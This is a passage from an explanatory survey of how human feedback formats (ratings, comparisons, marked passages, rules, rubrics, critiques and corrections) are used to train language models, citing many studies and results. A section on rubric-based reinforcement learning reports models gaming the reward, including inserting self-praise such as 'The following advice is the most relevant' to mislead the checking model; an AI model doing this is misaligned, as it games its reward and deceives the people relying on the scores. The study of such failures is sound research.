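|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree in about 60% of cases, counting every pair where only one format gave a tie. Outright contradictions are much rarer, but agreement is still poor. The two formats agreed on 41% of the pairs judged by humans. Two unrelated sets of judgements with the same proportions of ties and wins would have agreed on about 33% by chance.

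Some of the mismatch comes from using different people for each format. A fourth rater's comparisons agreed with the majority of the other three only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side chose a tie. But GPT-3.5 gave both ratings and comparisons and was no more consistent, so a change of rater can't be the whole explanation. The format may also change what raters look for. In one example, raters who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored the dense answer by itself marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

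The researchers then trained a reward model on each format, using GPT-3.5's feedback because they had too little from people. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each new prompt, and the reward model picked one. When human raters compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with comparison training and to 39.2% with rating training. When raters scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with comparison training and 5 with rating training. Testing with comparisons may therefore favour models trained on comparisons. The reward model trained on comparisons also had almost twice as many judgements to learn from.

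### Reward models trained on the same answers

A year later, NVIDIA ran a better-matched experiment, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The same raters scored two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie. At least three people judged nearly every pair. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements, discarded pairs on which these still differed widely, and left pairs without a clear winner out of training. After this filtering, agreement between raters rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 7,118 pairs remained.

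In this study the formats mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is partly because raters compared the answers just after scoring them, and the researchers had removed the most disputed pairs. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

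Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on each format and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher.

| Training data and method | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
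| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

The preference strength, m, is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Used as a margin, m changes the loss to −log σ(winner − loser − m), so training pushes the winner's score further above the loser's when the preference is stronger. A rater's stated certainty could serve as m in the same way. Used as a weight, m multiplies the ordinary loss, as if the pair appeared m times in the data.

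The researchers conclude that the format matters little if the training method uses all the information in the judgements. The best single-format results differ by 0.3 points (roughly nine tasks), too little to rank them. Models trained on comparisons without preference strengths scored 1.5 points lower than those trained on ratings, and weighting the comparisons by strength recovered most of that difference. RewardBench consists of comparisons, so the test can't have favoured ratings. Models trained on ratings also give scores with a fixed meaning, from 0 for unhelpful to 4 for perfectly helpful, so developers can discard every fine-tuning answer below a chosen score. In contrast, scores from the best model that had also trained on comparisons ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

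The training method used afterwards made a much larger difference. In the Arena Hard benchmark, another language model judges a model's answers against GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 70B started at 55.7 and scored about 53 after direct preference optimisation. With reinforcement learning it scored 58.6 or 85.0, depending on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation did improve Llama on the other two benchmarks, but never beat reinforcement learning. The reward model used in reinforcement learning had also learned from ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

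### Newer tests

Researchers have since questioned whether Bradley-Terry is the best way to use comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that classifiers that judged each answer separately as a likely winner or loser generally outperformed Bradley-Terry models on two public datasets. Comparing answers to different prompts also produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. However, the study used an existing reward model instead of human raters, and people may find it much harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and an explanation of tax law.

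Comparisons may also be easier to manipulate than ratings. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to answers rated by language models. The preferred answer changed in about 35% of cases with comparisons and 9% with ratings. Surface differences may stand out more when two answers appear together, and a small boost may not be enough to change a score on a coarse scale. Human raters could react differently.

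*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers more formats than any of these studies, but it tests them on control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or steering a car through traffic. For each of ten tasks, the researchers generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description from the known reward function or from expert programs. Other formats often matched or outperformed comparisons. Descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar situations, generally did best and remained effective when the researchers added errors. The results may not apply to dialogue, because none of the feedback came from people. The added errors were random and of comparable size in every format, whereas people may make different mistakes when they score than when they compare. Conversations also have no known reward function for calculating correct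 ratings, and the corrections came from programs that could already do the task well. The researchers leave language models and real human feedback to future work.

### Can comparisons identify the best model?

Even perfectly accurate comparisons don't record how much each difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this can leave developers with the wrong model. For example, suppose training could produce either of two models. The safe model corrects dangerous medical advice, which raises one answer from 2 to 7 on a ten-point scale. The stylish model leaves the medical error but improves the wording of two other answers from 8 to 8.5. The stylish model wins two of the three comparisons, although the safe model adds 5 points in total and the stylish model adds only 1.

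| Prompt | Safe model's gain | Stylish model's gain | Winner of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 5 | 0 | Safe model |
| History question | 0 | 0.5 | Stylish model |
| Cookery question | 0 | 0.5 | Stylish model |
| Total | 5 | 1 | Stylish model, 2 to 1 |

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always avoid this mistake with comparisons alone. For example, two developers might be choosing between a model that is better on a medical question and one that is better on a history question. One developer cares more about medicine and the other more about history, but they agree on which answer to each question is better. Their raters therefore produce identical comparisons. An algorithm given only comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them however many comparisons they collect.

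The proof assumes that raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A rater could resolve the example without numbers by saying that correcting the medical advice matters more than improving the other two answers. Comparing answers to different prompts may not convey this, because the better answer may be the smaller improvement.

The proof also leaves out the variation among raters, which Bradley-Terry uses to estimate the strength of a preference. If 60 raters in 100 prefer an answer, the formula gives it a lead of 0.4, and if 99 prefer it, a lead of 4.6. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose correct spelling over an obvious mistake, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. They also point out that most datasets compare each pair of answers only once. A reward model can partly make up for that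 by learning from similar pairs, but it still can't distinguish an obvious difference from an important one.

There must also be a trade-off between fixing the medical advice and fixing the style, because comparisons would select a model that could do both. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training made some cases worse while improving others, although a different training run might have avoided this.

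Developers choose whether to add up gains. If they do, eleven small improvements in style would total 5.5 and outweigh the medical correction. A developer who considers dangerous advice unacceptable however much the style improves would reject that result, even if the ratings were perfect.

Whitfill and Slocum don't recommend ordinary ratings either, since an answer that scores 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one that scores 1. They asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, though nobody actually paid. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum then changed direct preference optimisation so that the gap between two answers had to match the stated payment.

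One experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Although the theorem shows that comparisons can pick the wrong model, ordinary direct preference optimisation picked the model raters preferred in 83% of 401 cases, and the version with payments did so in 90%.

The evidence from full training of a 7-billion-parameter model is weaker. On new pairs, both versions favoured the raters' choice about 51% of the time. Weighting each pair by the stated payment gave 56.7% for the version with payments and 52.8% for the ordinary one. The version with payments was better on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%). Whitfill and Slocum wanted this shift in priorities, but neither version beat chance on substance. On Arena-Hard, the version with payments beat GPT-4 in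 5.9% of cases and the ordinary version in 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum give no error estimates for these results.

### Where rating scales go wrong

Ratings can correct the choice between the safe and stylish models only if a point means much the same to every rater. Suppose a cautious rater, who mostly uses the middle of the scale, gives the medical correction a gain of 1, while a more expressive rater gives each improvement in style a gain of 2. The ratings now favour the stylish model by 4 to 1. Comparisons avoid this problem within a prompt, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change which answer the rater prefers.

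Raters use scales differently. In the 2023 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of answers scored above 4 out of 7. People gave a large share of them a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. On average, one person's score differed by 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others. An error of that size could easily hide an improvement in style, though rarely a dangerous mistake.

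Developers can rescale each rater's scores to have the same average and spread. This assumes that the raters saw answers of similar quality, because a rater who happened to get worse answers would look too strict. Rescaling also can't correct the scores of a rater who doesn't know the subject.

One compromise is to ask raters which response is better and then by how much. Raters may still disagree about what "much better" means, but if developers use the strength of the preference only as a weight, that disagreement affects how much a comparison counts, not which response won. In NVIDIA's experiment, weighting raised the score of the comparison-trained reward model by 1.2 points. Lambert notes that some developers have collected preference strengths on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a win or loss before training the reward model.

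## Does it help to say exactly what went wrong?

A verdict, rating or comparison judges an answer as a whole, even if only one sentence in it is wrong. Raters can be more specific by naming the kind of fault, marking the passage that contains it, or identifying which step of the model's work failed. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked raters which step had failed, and also collected verdicts, critiques and corrections in the same chatbot conversations. Their data can be used to compare how much a model learned from each kind of feedback.

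### Four kinds of feedback on the same conversations

The Meta researchers first asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. The crowdworkers came up with 1,108 tasks, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Raters then worked through a task with a chatbot and judged whether each reply was good. If it was bad, they wrote a critique and chose whether a better search query, better use of the search results or some other change would have improved it. Depending on their choice, they then wrote a better query, marked the relevant part of the results or wrote a better reply. The chatbot continued from the improved version, so a bad reply did not spoil the rest of the conversation.

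The dataset, called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), contains over 14,000 dialogues. In the first round of training data, raters approved about half of 38,523 replies. They blamed the search query for 5,179 of the others, the use of the search results for 6,875 and something else for 6,601.

Xu and colleagues trained two chatbots with about 3 billion parameters each. BlenderBot 2 reads its search results and writes a reply in one step. SeeKeR first writes out the relevant information and then uses it to write the reply. The researchers used each kind of feedback differently:

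| Feedback | How the researchers trained on it |
|---|---|
| Correction | Fine-tuned the chatbot to produce the rater's better reply |
| Critique | Fine-tuned the chatbot to produce the critique, with special tokens to mark it as feedback |
| Component feedback | Fine-tuned the chatbot on the better queries and the relevant passages |
| Verdict | Trained a classifier to recognise good replies, or used DIRECTOR |

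The method for critiques trains the chatbot to predict what the rater will write, similar to Weston's forward prediction. Later methods first convert the critique into a corrected answer.

### Using verdicts to choose each word

A classifier trained on verdicts can pick the best of several finished replies, but this only helps if one of them is good. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, used verdicts earlier, while the model is still choosing its words. They gave a language model two output layers, which share the rest of the network. The first is the usual one and gives every token a probability of coming next. The second is a classifier that estimates, for every possible next token, the probability that the text will be good if the model adds that token. DIRECTOR combines the two:

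P(token) = P_LM(token) · P_good(token)^γ / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1, and γ sets the weight of the classifier. When γ is 0, the classifier has no effect.

Suppose the model has written "Summer is warmer because Earth is". The usual layer gives "closer" a probability of 60%, "tilted" 30% and all other tokens a combined 10%. If the classifier scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, and γ is 1, the probability of "closer" falls to 16% and the probability of "tilted" rises to 71%.

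Ordinary fine-tuning can only leave out bad replies, but DIRECTOR uses them to train the classifier. Labelling a whole reply as bad still doesn't identify the bad word. Every token in the reply gets the same label, so the classifier has to learn from many replies which tokens matter.

Arora and colleagues tested DIRECTOR on replies to toxic comments. A separate safety classifier accepted 90% of its replies, compared with 61% for the original model and 75% when a classifier chose among finished replies. DIRECTOR took 0.32 seconds per reply and the original model 0.23. Two methods that used a second model to guide each word took 2.0 and 3.7 seconds.

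### Which feedback improved the chatbots most

After training the chatbots, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to each version. The table gives the percentage of replies the crowdworkers judged good.

| Training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Critiques | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Verdicts, choosing among finished replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Verdicts with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
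| Corrections | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Component feedback | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Component feedback and verdicts with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Component feedback was the best single kind for both chatbots, and adding verdicts improved results further. Corrections beat verdicts by 2.5 points on BlenderBot 2, but verdicts with DIRECTOR beat corrections by 3.3 points on SeeKeR. This may be because SeeKeR already gave good replies half of the time, which left less for corrections to add. In Weston's study, corrections also helped most when right answers were rare. This explanation is only a guess, because the two chatbots also differ in design.

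Raters giving component feedback located the fault and also corrected earlier steps by supplying a better query or the relevant passage. The first round of training data had about 12,000 of these corrections but only 6,601 corrected replies, so the larger number may explain some of component feedback's advantage.

The design of the chatbot also affected what it could learn from this feedback. Training SeeKeR on the feedback reduced both bad search queries and poor use of the search results. Training BlenderBot 2 on it reduced bad queries from 12.1% to 8.4% of replies, but poor use of results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. BlenderBot 2 has no separate step for selecting information, so the researchers could not train selection directly.

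Crowdworkers also rated each conversation out of 5, and these ratings did not always follow the share of good replies. Verdicts with DIRECTOR barely changed the average rating, which went from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR. Component feedback raised it to 3.35 and 3.64, and adding verdicts raised it to 3.38 and 3.73.

The feedback was also useful for a much larger model. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on component feedback about the smaller chatbots' replies and on other dialogue data. It gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a model of the same size that was given only a few examples of the task. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the other dialogue data.

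### Separate rules for separate faults

Component feedback suits a chatbot that works in steps, but raters can apply rule labels to any dialogue. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used rule labels to train DeepMind's Sparrow, which they built from a 70-billion-parameter language model. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening."

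Raters had two main tasks. In one, they compared several possible replies and picked the best. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether they had succeeded. The original model rarely produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, so ordinary conversations would have contained few violations to learn from.

The two tasks trained separate kinds of reward model. A preference model learned from the comparisons to score replies. A rule model took a dialogue and the text of one rule and estimated the probability that the dialogue broke that rule, so the same model could check every rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the preference score with the average result over all the rules.

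Training the model on preferences alone made raters like its replies more, but the model also broke more rules. Many of the raters who compared replies had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that these raters sometimes chose a reply without realising that it broke a rule.

Sparrow could also search Google, and raters saw an extract from the results beside the reply. They judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the extract supported it. The extract can help raters who don't know the answer. A rater who believes that summer is warm because Earth is closer to the Sun might change their mind after reading that Earth is closest in January.

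When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, less often than the versions without this training. When it answered a factual question with evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Both figures are for a version that wrote eight replies and used the reward models to choose one. With only two replies to choose from, the second figure was 68%, about the same as the 70% for an untrained version that decided when to search. Choosing among eight replies from the untrained model gave 71%, so Sparrow reached 78% only with both the training and eight replies to choose from.

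An extract can support an answer and still be wrong. Some of the researchers therefore checked 100 of Sparrow's conversations against other sources and rated about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. In these conversations, raters asked ordinary factual questions and did not try to trick Sparrow into making mistakes.

### What specific rules catch and miss

Glaese and colleagues tested whether the separate rules were worth the effort. They collected 1,078 dialogues in which raters tried to make the model either break one specific rule or make harmful statements in general. Other raters then checked each dialogue against every rule, including a general rule against harm, with two raters for each rule. Inter-rater agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific rules into a single judgement of whether the model had broken any, and 0.37 when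 they asked only whether the dialogue was harmful.

A reward model given the rules also learned faster. In 85% of cases, it scored a dialogue with a violation higher than one without, compared with 77% for a model trained only to recognise harm in general. With half the training data, it reached 81%. The two models differed in other ways, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

Specific rules take more of the raters' time if raters have to check every one. Each rater was given at most five rules per dialogue to avoid fatigue, so checking all 23 would take five raters. Normally, a rater judged only the rule they had tried to make the model break.

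A list of rules also leaves gaps. When raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. Training also did not reduce violations of some listed rules, namely those on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers had collected fewer examples for these rules out of concern for the raters' well-being, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported medical claims or even stereotypes.

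Some faults don't show up in any single conversation. If a model rarely mentions women when users ask about notable scientists, each reply can follow the rule against stereotypes while the replies as a whole are biased. The researchers measured such bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the model favours stereotypes no more often than it goes against them. Despite the rule, reinforcement learning slightly increased Sparrow's bias on two tests. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, which tests assumptions about gender and occupation. On questions that the model could not answer from the information given, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the second increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often.

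### Marking the faulty passage

A rule label identifies the kind of fault in a dialogue, but not its location. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark irrelevant or repetitive text, and false or unverifiable statements, in answers of a few sentences. The crowdworkers also noted when an answer left out important information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of fault.

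Suppose a model answers the question about summer with two sentences: "Earth's axis is tilted. Earth is also closer to the Sun in summer." For each sentence, the model gains or loses 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy. Both sentences are relevant, but only the first is true, so the first scores 0.8 and the second −0.2. The model also gets a score for completeness at the end of the answer. In the usual kind of RLHF, the whole answer gets one score, which doesn't show that the second sentence was the problem.

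Raters took about six minutes per question to mark the faults in one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Raters often disagreed about where a fault began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one. The reward models therefore scored whole sentences for accuracy and shorter segments for relevance.

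Wu and colleagues trained one version of a small language model, T5-large, on this feedback and another on comparisons. Both made fewer factual errors than before. The answers of the version trained on comparisons also became less relevant and more repetitive, while those of the version trained on marked passages did not. Raters preferred the marked-passage version's answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the comparison version's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That is a lead of 12 on 200 questions, which could easily be chance, so the evidence is stronger for the individual faults than for overall quality.

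The researchers also trained the model without one of the three reward models. In the table, relevance and accuracy are the shares of text that the reward models classified as free of faults, and completeness is an average score.

| Fault left out of the reward | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Length, relative to full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Irrelevance and repetition | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 176% |
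| False statements | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 77% |
| Missing information | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 92% |

Each quality got worse when the model was trained without a reward for it. Without a penalty for irrelevance, the model copied long passages from its source material, which made its answers more complete. It answered briefly and made things up when there was no penalty for false statements. A fault that developers don't penalize may therefore become more common during training, because it can help the model earn the other rewards.

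### Turning marked passages into comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version was paired with the one before it and treated as the winner of the comparison.

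Raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose the better of two answers, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted passages in them. Highlighting added only 9% to the time because raters had to read both long answers carefully in either case. The highlights gave the researchers about nine additional comparisons from each pair of answers.

With human judges, the model trained on rewritten answers had an Elo score (the kind used to rank chess players) of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons had a score of 1465. A gap of this size corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The model trained on rewritten answers also had more comparisons to learn from, but this explains little of the gain, since a version trained on only as many as the other methods scored 1620.

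Raters in this experiment agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47), but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the raters weren't asked to find every fault, so one rater might well agree with another's marks without having made them. An unmarked passage may therefore still have faults. Wu and colleagues treated unmarked sentences as free of faults, which is safer when raters are told to look for every error.

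The method also depends on the model's ability to fix a fault once a rater has pointed it out. CH-Wang and colleagues tested only a model with 8 billion parameters and don't know whether the method would improve today's strongest models.

### Writing the criteria in advance

Raters have to read every answer to mark its faults, which is impractical when reinforcement learning produces thousands of answers. With a rubric, people write a list of criteria for a prompt before training, and a language model checks each answer against the list. Unlike Sparrow's rules, which applied to every conversation, a rubric can specify what a good answer to one question should contain.

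Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things the answer should avoid. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out a weakness of this sum: an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up for it with easier ones. For example, a rubric for the seasons question might produce these scores:

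| Criterion | Weight | Clear answer that blames distance | Technical answer that names the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the tilt of Earth's axis | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Says that the hemispheres have opposite seasons | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives an everyday example | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

Training on this rubric would favour the wrong answer. Adding a criterion with a weight of −5 for blaming distance would reduce that answer's reward to 0.17, but the rubric's writer would have to anticipate the mistake. Developers can also give credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them.

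Good rubrics take a lot of writing. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used human-written rubrics with an average of 10 criteria for everyday prompts and 18 for scientific ones. The rubrics for their 3,364 training prompts contained about 49,000 criteria in total. Fewer prompts may be enough to improve a model. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 examples with expert rubrics raised a model's score by 8.4 points on a separate instruction-following test.

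Language models can write rubrics more cheaply than people can, but the results are mixed. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* cites an accuracy gap of about 27 points between human-written and machine-written rubrics applied by the same model. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that machine-written rubrics for medical questions lacked the clinical detail of human ones. However, *Writer-R1* (2026) found that in creative writing and similar tasks, answers revised with machine-written criteria scored as well as or slightly better than those revised with human-curated ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), rubrics that a language model wrote using reference answers in place of expert guidance matched human preferences better than rubrics written without such answers.

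### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can earn a higher rubric score without giving better answers, either because the model that checks the criteria makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model as the checker. Three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

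With GPT-4o-mini as the weak checker, the rewards kept rising, but many were undeserved. By the end of training, all three stronger models rejected 65% of the criteria that the checker had newly credited on medical questions and 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, these rates stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or crediting a claim that the answer never made. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak checker lost a quarter of its improvement in the second half of training, while the model trained with the stronger checker kept improving.

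A better checker did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Strong language models preferred the trained model's answers to the original's when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics had no criteria with negative weights, and most of the gains came from criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. T5-large changed in a similar way when Wu and colleagues removed the penalty for irrelevance. The judges in the newer experiment were all language models, so it doesn't show whether people would also have preferred the original.

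Fixed rubrics can also miss faults that appear only during training. Rezaei and colleagues describe models that learned to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which misled the checker. They show that if an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, missing criteria can distort each training step at most in proportion to their total weight. A missing criterion therefore does little harm if it is minor, but can push training in the wrong direction if it is important.

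Their solution is to add criteria during training. A language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria per prompt. This improved results by up to 8% over training with the fixed rubrics alone. People also need to predict fewer faults in advance, but the method can only add a criterion for a difference that the comparing model detects and judges correctly.

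## How do models learn from written critiques and corrections?

While rubrics reduce written judgements to points, developers can also train on the critiques and corrections that raters write for a particular answer. A model can learn to imitate a correction, but if it imitated critiques, it would reply to users with criticism rather than answers. Developers can instead have a model rewrite the answer using the critique, then train on the new version. They can also use critiques to train a reward model that explains its judgements. In a newer approach, developers train the dialogue model to predict the critique, or to answer as well without a critique as it does with one.

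### Imitating the correction

In supervised fine-tuning on a correction, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training pushes the model towards the token with strength 1 − p. Suppose a rater writes that summer is warmer "owing to the tilt of Earth's axis", and the model gave "owing" a probability of 1% and "tilt" 30%. The losses are 4.6 and 1.2, and the pushes are 0.99 and 0.70, so the model learns the rater's wording at least as strongly as the fact.

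Corrections also take raters the most work, so developers rarely have many. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, fine-tuned BlenderBot 2 on 1,376 of the corrections in Xu and colleagues' FITS dataset. The share of replies that crowdworkers judged good rose from 33.2% to 39.4%, but their average rating of whole conversations fell from 3.09 to 2.89 out of 5. Training on all 6,601 corrections had raised the share of good replies only about one point higher, but those conversations were rated 3.37.

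### Rewriting an answer with the help of a critique

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) compared critiques with corrections on the same 5,000 Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions wrote three summaries of each post. A rater compared two of them, described the most important fault in the third, and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens.

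The researchers turned the critiques into training data in three steps. First, the model read the post, its own summary and the critique, and wrote five revisions. The same model then estimated how likely each revision was to have incorporated the critique, and the researchers kept the one with the highest estimate. Finally, they fine-tuned the original GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone, so the trained model doesn't need a critique to write a better summary.

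Human judges then compared each model's summaries of new posts with summaries written by people.

| Model | Share of summaries that beat the human one |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on raters' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing among 64 summaries | 50.8% |

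The raters' own summaries were better than the revisions, yet the revisions were at least as useful for training. The 2.4-point difference in favour of revisions could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, but revisions also did better with smaller training sets. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to imitate revisions more closely than it can imitate human writing. To their surprise, training on revisions moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than training on human summaries did.

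Comparisons contributed more than critiques to the final score. Using a reward model trained on the raters' comparisons to choose among 64 summaries from the original model already beat every fine-tuned model that gave a single summary. The two kinds of feedback worked best together, although generating 64 summaries to use one takes much more computation per answer. The 50.8% also comes from a separate round of judging.

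Many revisions did not fix the fault that the rater had named:

| Version of the summary | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without seeing the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revised with the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Much of the improvement came from simply asking the model to try again. Even the best revisions still had the main fault more than 40% of the time, compared with 26% for summaries that raters wrote from scratch. The judges also favoured length, preferring the longest of the five revisions to a random one in 65% of cases, but the model's own pick to a random one in only 56%.

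In 2023, only very large models could make much use of critiques. When researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 1.7% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Later models need far fewer parameters. In 2026, Song and colleagues used critiques successfully with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

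### Spreading a few corrections over many conversations

A year before the summarisation study, Shi and colleagues tried to make critiques useful to a small model. People who talked to the chatbot BlenderBot 3 gave a verdict on only 5% to 6% of its replies. Users more often explain a fault in their next message, sometimes with a correction. To reproduce this situation, the researchers kept all the written critiques in the FITS conversations, but kept the verdicts and corrections for only a random 20% of the chatbot's replies.

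JUICER uses two helper models, both trained on the labelled 20% of the data. A classifier estimates whether a reply was good, and a corrector reads a bad reply and the critique that followed it, then writes a better reply. The classifier first labels the remaining replies as good or bad. For each bad reply, the corrector writes 60 candidates and the classifier picks the most promising one. The chatbot then trains on the good replies and the new corrections.

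In one conversation, a user asked which two sides fought in the Wars of the Roses, and the chatbot answered the English and the French. The rater wrote only that this looked wrong and differed from the search results. The corrector named the houses of York and Lancaster. It also had search results, so the critique only needed to direct it to them.

| Training of BlenderBot 2 | Good replies | Average rating out of 5 |
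|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| 20% of corrections | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| All component feedback and verdicts, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 |

JUICER came within 1.5 points of the best result from the full dataset using a fifth of the verdicts and corrections. Shi and colleagues also improved on DIRECTOR, which trains its classifier to treat every token in a bad reply as bad. Corrections often keep part of the original reply, and 28% of the tokens in bad replies also appeared in the correction. When they labelled those tokens as good, the share of good replies reached 47.8%, although the average rating was slightly lower, at 3.25.

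The corrector needed training for this to work. When the researchers simply instructed BlenderBot 2 to revise its replies using the critiques, and then trained the chatbot on the revisions, its replies overlapped with raters' corrections no more than before.

JUICER also depends on users who explain what went wrong. Adding the user's next message raised the classifier's accuracy from about 75% to 95% on FITS, where raters had to write a critique after every bad reply. On 923 replies from the public version of BlenderBot 3, where explanations were optional, it raised accuracy only from 57% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Shi and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on feedback from the public version, so the 45.5% shows what is possible when critiques are plentiful.

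### A critic and an editor

NVIDIA later collected critiques and corrections on a much larger scale and for current models. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries. Raters for scientific and programming questions needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree or software engineering experience. They could check facts online but could not use a language model.

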